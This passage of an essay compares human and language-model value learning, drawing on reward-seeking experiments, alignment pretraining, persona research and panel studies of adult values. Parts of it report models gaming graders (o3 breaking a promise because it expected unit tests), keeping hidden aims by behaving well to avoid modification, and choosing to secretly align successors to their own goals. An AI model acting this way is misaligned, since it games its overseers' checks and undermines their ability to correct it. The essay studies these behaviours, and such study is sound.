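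The o3 result comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. The finetuning may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result would be hard to interpret, because they had to revise their own documents and training many times before the method worked. These results do not establish Meinke's claim that models now tend to become reward-seekers quite generally.

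The finding still matters for the comparison with brains because no reward was changing the models while they took these tests, yet the late version of o3 acted on beliefs about what a grader would reward. Training had left it with a disposition that worked without further reward. The model also seems to have known what its developers wanted without being motivated by it. In one transcript, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise. The researchers picked that transcript by hand, but the difference between 87% and 9% comes from about 300 runs in each condition.

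Belrose and Pope could describe this disposition as a habit that coding tasks trigger, and Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as dependent on context. On either description, the network represented a value correctly but did something else. The test cannot show whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another end.

### Which traits spread during training

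Reward-seeking could spread without any grader rewarding it directly. Soubki and colleagues give a formula, known in biology as the Price equation, for how any trait becomes more or less common over a training step. When an answer's trait score is fixed, the change in the trait's average level equals the covariance between that score and the factor by which the step multiplies the answer's probability.

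In the two-answer example, training multiplies the probability of the rewarded answer by about 1.24 and that of the other by 0.76. If the rewarded answer also flatters the user and the other doesn't, the covariance between the multiplier and flattery is 0.12, so flattery rises from 50% to 62% of answers even though the reward didn't depend on flattery. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking.

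One experiment tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test, because following suggestions had gone along with being right during training.

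A habit that helps with every task has an advantage over one that helps with only a few. Suppose training includes 1,000 tasks, split evenly among 100 kinds. A trick that works on one kind can earn credit on 10 tasks, while asking what the grader will check might earn credit on all 1,000. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, though he noted that training selects just as much for doing the rewarded tasks.

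*Physics of RL* explores the idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough, and the rarer it is, the more diverse they must be. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across environments.

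Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of the cognitive patterns that training selects. A cognitive pattern is a computation that influences what a model does, often only in certain contexts, and training makes it more or less influential. This is close to what Belrose and Pope mean by habits. A pattern such as "find out what the grader wants and do that" would also be a habit, but it can produce very different behavior when the model's beliefs change. Describing a model as a collection of habits therefore does not rule out goal-directed behavior.

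### Signals inside the network

Some networks also carry information that resembles the brain's reward signals. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of "dopamine neurons" in language models, whose activity reflects temporal-difference errors. To find them, the researchers stop a model's answer after each paragraph, let the model finish it many times, and use the average reward as an estimate of the expected reward at that point. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed when started before a paragraph and 3 of 10 succeed when started after it, the estimate falls by 0.5. The researchers then train a probe, a simple program, to estimate these changes from the network's internal activity.

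A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. If a frozen model uses that information, it could guide the model through a problem, as a sense of being on the wrong track guides a person. But the model would learn nothing from it that carried over to the next problem, just like the toy learner with a learning rate of zero.

Changing the activity inside a model gives better evidence that a signal matters. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. They also report that a monitor found signs that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. These findings concern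 representations of being graded, not a reward signal of the model's own.

### Would training remove an aim that is never acted on?

End-to-end training works backward from the model's answer to calculate how much a small change to each weight would have raised or lowered the probability of that answer. It can therefore change any part of the network, unless developers keep some layers fixed. In the essay that Byrnes criticized, Pope and Belrose infer that an AI could not easily keep a secret plan to kill people, because training would take apart the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance.

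Byrnes doubts this and gives the counterexample of a person who keeps a secret desire for years. A defender of Pope and Belrose might answer that brains learn differently. Dopamine acts mainly on recently active connections, whereas a gradient gives each weight its own correction. A brain might therefore keep a circuit that gradient-based training would change.

But a correction can be zero when a circuit is inactive in every training situation. A small change to its weights then typically has no effect on the answers, so the reward provides no signal to change them. In a simple version of this case, from the experiments on trait hitchhiking, Soubki and colleagues trained a policy that chose among 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. Where no action displayed a trait, reward could not make the trait more or less common.

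Such an aim could still disappear for other reasons. The circuit may share weights with other circuits that training does change. Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which gradually weakens a circuit that training doesn't reinforce. Belrose and Pope's objection to goal slots applies here too, because machinery that serves no purpose in training takes up capacity that the network could use for something else. This matters more when the network has less spare capacity.

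Training can change every weight without rebuilding the network. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a rank-one part of the weight change accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning. A rank-one change to a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights can alter all million entries, but 2,000 numbers are enough to specify it. If training for good conduct works in a similarly simple way, much of what pretraining built could survive it.

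A secret aim can, however, influence what a model does during training. A model might behave well to get the grader's approval, or to avoid being modified so that it can pursue something else later. The aim then helps produce the good answers, and training can strengthen the circuits behind it along with the good behavior. Højmark and colleagues make this point about reward-seekers, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward does nothing that training would penalize. Pope and Belrose's argument works best for an aim that uses up capacity without improving the score, and is much weaker for one that helps the model earn its rewards.

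## Do children learn values from reward while language models copy them?

A language model can already write like a person before post-training rewards it, and Byrnes thinks this earlier ability explains most of what the model does. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observations directly into behavior. If the next letter in a training document is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. The model's prediction of what a person would write is therefore also its tendency to write it.

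In people, predicting and acting are separate. A girl who watches her cousin skateboard learns to predict what she will see and hear, such as the scrape of wheels on a curb. To skateboard herself, she has to send commands to her own muscles, and there is no straightforward way to turn her predictions into those commands. Byrnes concludes that people imitate others because they want to, consciously or not, and that this wish ultimately comes from reward. He points out that people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

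If Byrnes is right, training on many scenes of people giving money to beggars makes a model more likely to write generous replies, whether or not it wants anything. Copying people would also make it more likely to write a blackmailer's letter when the context calls for one, so copying does not guarantee good values.

### How much of a model's ability comes from imitation?

Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that when a language model does something skillful, 99% of the explanation is that people would do the same in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is post-training. He supports this with what he calls a "somewhat-made-up example", in which someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. The last column of the table counts each doubling of the chance of success as one bit.

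| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, which is a little less than 99%. All the numbers are guesses, though, and the result depends heavily on the first one. A longer proof would be even less likely to appear by chance, so pretraining's share would be larger. A mathematician using the model would probably care more that reward had raised its success rate from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 300 in 1,000.

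Byrnes also argues that post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Training on human feedback uses far less computation than pretraining, and training on verifiable rewards spends most of its computation on writing answers and makes relatively few weight updates. He therefore thinks post-training mostly favors some patterns a model has already learned over others. He warns that this might stop being true if training on verifiable rewards grew enough.

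Such training has since become a large part of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took 17% of the computation in one full training pipeline, not counting the computation used to generate data beforehand. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a fixed amount of computation to give reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes post-training as needing only a moderate amount of computation. But Lambert said in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, much as pretraining was in early 2023.

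Computation is a poor measure of how much a model learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks in which a model writes a million tokens, or pieces of words, and then learns only whether it passed or failed. That result provides less than one bit of information, roughly a millionth of what pretraining provides for the same amount of computation. If learning is measured by information, Byrnes's 1% for post-training would be far too high.

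The few bits of information that reward supplies can still matter a lot. For example, whether a proof works matters more than whether its author wrote "thus" or "hence". According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before, no matter how much computation they used while answering. Reward therefore seems to do more than favor patterns the model already had.

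All of these figures concern ability, and a model could get its ability from one stage and its values from another. Byrnes makes a separate argument about values, supported by a schematic diagram but no measurements. He argues that people who behave nicely in internet text usually keep doing so when circumstances change, so a model that copies them mostly will too. Training on human feedback then removes much of the grumpy and incoherent behavior, but it doesn't favor lasting niceness over niceness that ends in betrayal, because the two look the same to the people giving feedback. Training on verifiable rewards reinforces whatever succeeds, which he expects to make ruthless behavior more common. The single training run in which o3 came to side more with its grader fits this prediction.

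### A learner that remembers its caregiver's approval

On Byrnes's account, a child's values depend on reward, but much of that reward comes from other people who are often absent. If a father praises his daughter for sharing, something has to keep her sharing when he leaves the room. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval and use the prediction to reward themselves.

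They tested this idea in a computer simulation. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three blocks in its way. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches a green square. After 6,000 training episodes, the caregiver leaves for good.

Suppose the green square is four steps ahead. With the caregiver present, going there brings a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.18, for a net gain of 0.22 if we ignore the small discount for delay. Once the caregiver has gone, the trip brings only the penalty, so the agent would do better to stay where it is. An ordinary reinforcement learner learned to stay put, and its performance quickly fell to zero.

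Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the agent's action. This network trained only on rewards the caregiver had actually given. After the caregiver left, its predictions took the place of the missing rewards:

total reward = reward from the environment + caregiver's reward if present, or predicted reward if absent

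The agent with this network kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. A similar agent learned to help another player. The caregiver rewarded it when that player reached a goal, which the player could do only if the agent first moved a boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left, the agent kept moving boulders for the other player, while an agent without the internal reward stopped.

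The internal reward also helped the agent adapt to harder tasks. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one block and then tested them on grids with five. An agent with frozen weights kept some of its skill, but one that kept learning from its internal reward did significantly better, and about as well as one that still had a caregiver. Like the toy learner with its learning rate at zero, the frozen agent needed no further reward to keep what it had learned, but an agent needs the internal reward to keep learning without losing what the caregiver taught it.

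An internal reward can go wrong, however. When the second network had only a twelfth of the usual data, its predictions were inconsistent, and the agent learned to move in loops that scored well without reaching the green square. The agent also has to work out what it is being rewarded for, as a child does when she hears "well done", and it can mistake a means for an end. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver had rewarded it for moving the boulder, which might seem more natural, it would have learned that moving boulders was the goal.

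The second network resembles Byrnes's proposed detector of other people, since both learn only when someone is present and keep working when nobody is. It also resembles a language model's reward model, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out. But the agent keeps its second network when the caregiver leaves, while a language model is deployed without its reward model and would need to have learned something similar in its own weights.

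The simulation shows that remembered approval could keep a learner helping others, but it doesn't show that children work this way. It also doesn't explain why approval is rewarding, because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that their learners are socially motivated. Byrnes attributes that motivation to evolution.

Byrnes doubts that parents shape their children as much as people think. In the discussion under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he writes that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities, and that they are about equally similar whether they grow up in the same family or in different families in the same country. If children got most of their values from their own caregivers' approval, twins raised together should be more alike than twins raised apart.

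This doesn't rule out value internalization. Personality is not the same as values, and families in one country may praise their children for much the same things. Byrnes himself says that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had lived his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals. Children might therefore learn their values from the approval of a whole society, with any one caregiver making little difference.

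### Is culture enough without reward?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, objects that Byrnes gives innate social instincts too much credit. He argues that people learn much of their morality from culture, as part of their general picture of the world, and that reasoning about what they have learned can eventually change what they feel. His example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good for everyone affected. He says very few people had utilitarian intuitions before the 18th century, but some now feel them viscerally because of long exposure to the ideas.

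Millidge adds that innate compassion often fails even when people can see the suffering. He writes that almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history, although many people lived alongside slaves, and that few people today object to eating meat. He also thinks some moral rules spread because cooperation benefits even selfish people.

Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, particularly from those they see as high-status. He thinks utilitarian compassion for strangers extends ordinary compassion, and that other movements draw on spite, righteous anger or the desire for power, which are also innate. He points out that nobody has started a movement to make sure trees have an even number of leaves, a goal that no innate drive supports.

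The leaf example suggests that culture can't make people care about just anything, but it doesn't show how much innate drives determine what they care about. Slaveholders and abolitionists presumably had much the same drives, and Byrnes accepts that people's eventual values are complicated and perhaps underdetermined. Innate reward could be necessary for a person to care about anything without determining most of what they care about. In that case, Millidge would be largely right about where moral ideas come from, and Byrnes could still be right about why people act on them.

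Millidge thinks a language model might acquire good values in a similar way. Claude already reasons about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions that he suggests come from a mixture of pretraining text, people's discussions of morality and later training on AI feedback. He would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen person. Byrnes agrees that current language models are "basically fine" but does not expect the same of later AI that relies less on imitation. He also thinks the benefits of cooperation would not make an AI care about people if it didn't already.

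### Changing what a model reads

If pretraining copies values, changing the training text should change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

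The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in each of thousands of situations. In one, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly design it to follow the model's own. Only some of the situations resembled those in the synthetic documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices in situations like those in the documents | Bad choices in other situations |
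|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. The difference persisted after supervised finetuning and direct preference optimization. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

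After the same post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad examples may have made bad behavior easier to target in post-training. Perhaps a model that has learned to recognize deception is easier to train not to deceive.

Even if the models changed only their prediction of what an AI assistant would choose, Byrnes's point about pretraining applies, because a model that produces text by predicting an assistant's behavior acts on that prediction whenever it plays the assistant. Still, picking the honest option from two is much easier than staying honest through a long task with something to gain from lying. Tice and colleagues could not test the harder case because their models were too weak. They also did not test whether the effect survives training on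 verifiable rewards, the kind Byrnes worries about most.

Similar work also uses text on subjects other than AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on documents that associate compassion with good outcomes to training on examples of instructions and answers. It reports evidence that the documents are especially effective, although the cost of full training ruled out a clean comparison.

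### Do models copy everyone equally?

In his skateboarding example, Byrnes assumes that selective imitation is a sign of motivation. Language models also imitate selectively. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers finetuned models on short stories about people and then observed how the models behaved as assistants in ordinary conversations.

In one experiment, half the stories had a helpful character who started talking about bees when told not to do something. The other half had a dismissive character who started talking about crows in the same situation. After training, the assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. These figures average over versions with the bees and crows swapped, so the choice of animal does not explain the gap. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern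 reversed.

The stories could also pass on preferences that no character stated. In one set, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. In another, they seemed to enjoy it. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task.

| Stories in training | Chose the spreadsheet task |
|---|---|
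| Characters seem to like spreadsheets | 66% |
| No sign of a preference | 43% |
| Characters seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% |

This is close to a direct test of what Byrnes expects of people and models. His observer of the ice cream queue learned what someone else wanted without coming to want it, but the model began to avoid spreadsheets after being trained, without rewards, to imitate stories about characters who disliked them.

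Something other than admiration must explain why the models copy some characters and not others. *Story Imprinting* suggests that a model picks up a habit from a story when its internal state in the story resembles its state as the assistant. Post-training had already made the assistant helpful, so past reward could have influenced which characters it resembled. But the result largely held in a base model, which has had no post-training, when example dialogues made it act like a helpful or a dismissive assistant. Models can therefore imitate selectively without having been trained by reward.

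This weakens the skateboarding argument, since a child might copy people because she resembles them or already thinks of herself as one of them. To support Byrnes, an experiment would have to change what a child wants without changing the resemblance, and show that her copying changed. His argument about muscles doesn't depend on why she copies. Even if copying is automatic, she needs a mechanism for turning what she sees into what she does, which a pretrained language model doesn't need.

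A model can also pick up a harmful habit from a character it resembles. In another experiment, 100 of the 6,000 training stories had a helpful character who gave subtly bad advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. It otherwise remained helpful. Real models also train on stories about friendly experts with hidden faults, but these are mixed with far more text of other kinds, which might weaken the effect.

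### Rewards with inherited values

Post-training doesn't necessarily replace values that came from text, because the reward may contain them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, all of which started from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma families of language models.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", with words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. In earlier work,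 two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same human judgments, gave their highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and "Love".

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained language models, before anyone had trained them on preferences. They then trained their own reward models from both families, Llama and Gemma, with identical judgments and settings. The gap was widest at the start, and in a run with about 77,000 judgments it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 judgments. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

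One-word answers are a limited measure of values, and a preference for the word "love" isn't the same as love. The researchers also studied the scores without training new assistants to see how far the difference carries over. But the result shows that part of a language model's reward can come from copied text, unlike innate reward in the brain. An automatic checker, such as a program that tests code, doesn't inherit preferences about love or freedom from text either. As developers rely more on such checkers, less of the reward will carry values from text.

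### Post-training as the choice of a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, reward has a large effect on the model's values, but it mostly acts on characters the model has already learned from text.

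Their evidence includes cases where training on one behavior changes many others. Models that learn to write insecure code when asked for ordinary code may start saying that they want to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the model learns to write the same code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code unasked suggests a malicious character, while writing it on request suggests an obedient one. If training simply strengthened whatever the model did, we would not expect this difference.

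They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. A person could learn the same fact about a colleague without speaking any differently, whereas the model starts to act on a fact about a character as soon as it plays that character.

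*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from inside the network. It studies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers could use directions they extracted early in pretraining to change how strongly the fully post-trained model showed a trait. Post-training seems to have strengthened or weakened these existing traits without creating new ones.

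The bee and spreadsheet results are harder for the persona selection model to explain. The stories in those experiments were about people and gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant was like. Pretraining is also unlikely to have taught the model a character who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't". Training can evidently attach new habits to a character, as well as select among existing ones.

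Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They note that programs have learned to play chess and Go from random starting weights, so reward can produce goal-directed behavior even when there is no human character to copy. They expect that much more post-training could do the same in language models, but they did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

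They also describe how reward could create a goal that none of the copied characters has. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that holds a particular user's attention. Even if each character were a faithful copy of a kind of person, and none of them wanted to keep the user talking, the system as a whole would act as if it wanted to.

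## Do adult human values freeze as well?

According to the objection, reward keeps adjusting a person's values for life, whereas training has already fixed the values of a deployed language model. If most people's values settle by 25 or 30, that contrast is much weaker. A 50-year-old would be acting mainly on what she learned decades earlier, yet nobody doubts that she cares about things.

Social scientists study this with panel surveys, in which they ask the same people the same questions years apart. According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then their openness drops steeply and stays low. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) puts these years at 18 to 25. The increasing-persistence hypothesis is that people gradually become harder to change throughout their lives. A third possibility is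 lifelong openness, in which case a 60-year-old would revise her opinions about as readily as a 20-year-old in the same situation.

*Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) compared the first two hypotheses using American election surveys that followed voters from 1956 to 1960, from 1972 to 1976 and during 1980. *How are an individual’s political values formed?* describes the results as reasonable support for the impressionable-years hypothesis.

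Young adults might change more than older people only because more happens to them. They leave home, start jobs and meet people with different opinions, and an older person might change just as much after the same experiences. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tests this with the Watergate scandal and finds that younger people were more sensitive to it than older people, even with exposure to the event held constant.

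Not every attitude follows this pattern. Henry and Sears (2009) studied symbolic racism, a form of prejudice expressed in claims such as that Black Americans no longer face much discrimination. They found that it was already largely settled by voting age, kept hardening through adulthood and became less coherent in old age. The early settling fits the impressionable-years hypothesis and the later hardening fits increasing persistence, but neither predicts the decline in coherence in old age.

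### Do changes of opinion last?

People often give different answers to the same question in different years. Some have changed their minds, while others misread the question or were in an unusual mood. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used three answers from each person to tell these cases apart.

Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 2 out of 5 in one survey and 4 in the next. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for her third answer is 4. Kiley and Vaisey call this active updating. If she has a settled disposition and her answers vary around it, either answer could be the unusual one, so the best guess is their average, 3. They combined the two possibilities in one formula:

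expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how predictable people are overall. If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative, and there is no sign that changes persist. The closer φ is to 1, the more the later of those two answers matters.

They applied this to 183 items from the US General Social Survey, which questioned people three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Seventy-five items showed no sign of lasting change, and for most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third survey. Instead, 147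 did, so about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. That share did not exceed 5% on any item.

Age made a consistent difference on 22 of the 108 items that showed some lasting change, and on most of these, lasting change was more common among the young. For political ideology and trust in other people, there was no sign of lasting change after the age of 30. But on eight items, older people changed more. One was whether aging parents should live with their children, which many people may not have to think about until middle age.

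The method can miss real change. Random errors in people's answers push φ toward 0.5. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the shift changes the constant but not φ. Four years is also a short time to look for changes that might take decades.

Lersch addressed the last problem in 2023 with surveys from five countries that followed people for 3 to 36 years. In his model, each person's answers follow a line that can slope up or down over time. This model fitted 297 of 428 questions best, while 112 were more consistent with no lasting change. The average change was still small, at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Someone who kept moving in one direction at that rate for 50 years would end up about a third of a standard deviation from where she began.

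Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, report Lersch's figures and argue that researchers should ask how much people change instead of whether they do. Leaving aside temporary fluctuations and errors, they divide the variation in answers into stable differences between people and lasting changes within them:

share due to change = variation from change / (variation from change + variation from stable differences)

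Across 609 items from seven surveys, the median share was 9.4% and the highest was 26%. The share tended to be smaller for college graduates, which Edelmann and colleagues take as a sign that college settles people's views. These figures probably understate how much adult experience matters, because a conviction formed at 35 counts as a stable difference if the person joined the survey at 40. The share for the same question also tended to be larger when researchers followed people for longer.

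### Values and personality over longer periods

Psychologists have generally expected values, such as helping others, to be more stable than more specific opinions, such as a view on abortion law. There is less evidence about values, however. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier studies that followed adults' values long enough to show whether they change over the lifespan.

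One of these, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. It measured nine values, including benevolence, which covers caring for and helping others. The middle column of the table compares each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The last column shows whether people who valued benevolence more than others of their generation in 2008 still did in 2020. In both columns, 1 means the order did not change and 0 means the orders in the two years were unrelated.

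| Generation | Similarity of a person's own ranking | Stability of benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Generation X | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Baby boomers | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Silent generation (the oldest) | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The youngest generation, Millennials, changed most and came to value benevolence slightly more on average. We can't be sure that youth was the reason, because the study followed each generation only once and Millennials may be a more changeable group.

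Survey errors lower the correlation between two surveys, so a correlation well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that people changed much. Across the whole sample, the average correlation for a single value was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. If error alone kept the first figure below 1, the 12-year correlation without error would be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. Most people would then have roughly kept their place relative to others, with some real movement.

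In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed two groups of Germans. One consisted of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathizers, who were 28 on average when the study began measuring their values in 1999 and were surveyed until 2017. The other was a representative sample of 19,566 people, who were 21 on average in 1990 and were surveyed until 2016. All the values measured changed up to the age of 40. People came to care more about security, tradition and others' welfare, and less about success and power.

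That is well beyond the impressionable years, though part of the change may come from how the surveys measured values. In the representative sample, the items for security and tradition asked how important it was to have children and a happy partnership. Ratings on these items may have risen between 21 and 40 because people were starting families, not because they were becoming more traditional in general.

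Much larger studies exist for personality traits, such as conscientiousness. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and estimated how well people kept their position relative to others over about seven years. The correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. But *Personality stability and change*, which combines research published since 2005 on about 178,000 people, found little increase in stability after age 25.

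Even the newer result is not evidence that values freeze. If the correlation stops rising, people are still changing rank at about the same rate, unless measurement error explains all of the remaining movement. These correlations also can't detect a change that everyone shares. If all adults became equally more patient, each would keep the same rank, and the correlation would be perfect.

### Byrnes's two accounts

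Byrnes describes two ways in which reward might shape a person over a lifetime. In the first, which he calls continuous learning, people keep adopting the thoughts and behavior that their innate reward favors in their current surroundings. A girl learns what feels good around her parents, then around her friends, and eventually in adult society. In the second, learn-then-get-stuck, people acquire their habits in childhood and keep them whatever happens afterwards. Byrnes thinks people mostly learn continuously, although he accepts exceptions such as regional accents and some phobias.

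He also explains why parents would have little lasting influence despite years of praise and scolding. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might have them 3,000 times a day, by his rough figure, and each one is rewarding. Her parents praise her only a few times a day, and because they can't see her thoughts, they sometimes do it while she is planning to disobey. She may not even enjoy the praise. As an adult, she moves house, changes jobs and falls in love, and each change gives her a chance to discover ways of living that suit her better.

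One reader objected that a person can explore only a small part of the possible ways to live, and that getting from one part to another might take longer than a lifetime. If so, childhood could have permanent effects even on people who never stop learning. Someone who grew up without music might never pick up a violin, even if they would have loved it.

#### The evidence from twins

Byrnes's main evidence is that adult personality depends considerably on genes and very little on which family raised a person. He suggests that innate reward differs from person to person, partly because of genes, and that adults drift toward whatever their own reward favors.

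Twin studies estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. In the simplest version, the genetic share of the differences between people is twice the gap between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If identical twins' answers correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, genes account for 40% of the differences. Surroundings that the twins share account for another 20%, and the rest comes from experiences they don't share and from measurement error. The calculation assumes, among other things, that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' are.

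In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (2009), Hatemi, Funk and colleagues followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early 20s, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among people who had left their parents' home, and it stayed stable for the rest of adult life.

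Continuous learning predicts this. While a young man lives with his parents, he may find agreeing with them more pleasant than arguing. Once he has moved out, opinions that suit his own temperament can replace theirs. If childhood had fixed his attitudes, his family's influence should have lasted.

But people usually leave home during their impressionable years, so the finding is evidence against values freezing in childhood but only weak evidence against their freezing at 25. A genetic influence that stays stable for the rest of life doesn't settle whether adult values freeze either. Innate reward might still be maintaining a 50-year-old's attitudes, or her attitudes might have come to match it when she was 23 and then stopped changing.

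Other twin research doesn't show the same pattern. PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently* describes a study of twins aged 15, 21 and 27 in which the genetic influence on authoritarianism and on a preference for dominance did not grow with age. Influences shared only by the two twins were almost absent at 15 but mattered at 21 and 27, perhaps because twins discuss politics with each other once they can vote. The researchers compared different people at each age, so they couldn't see whether anyone's attitudes changed after a move.

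Surveying the same twins repeatedly can show more about change. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* describes a study of 2,471 pairs, born between 1970 and 1989, who were surveyed in 2009, 2012 and 2019. Changes in their ideology came mainly from their environment. This is consistent with people still learning as their lives change, though errors in their answers can also look like effects of the environment.

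#### The shift on same-sex marriage

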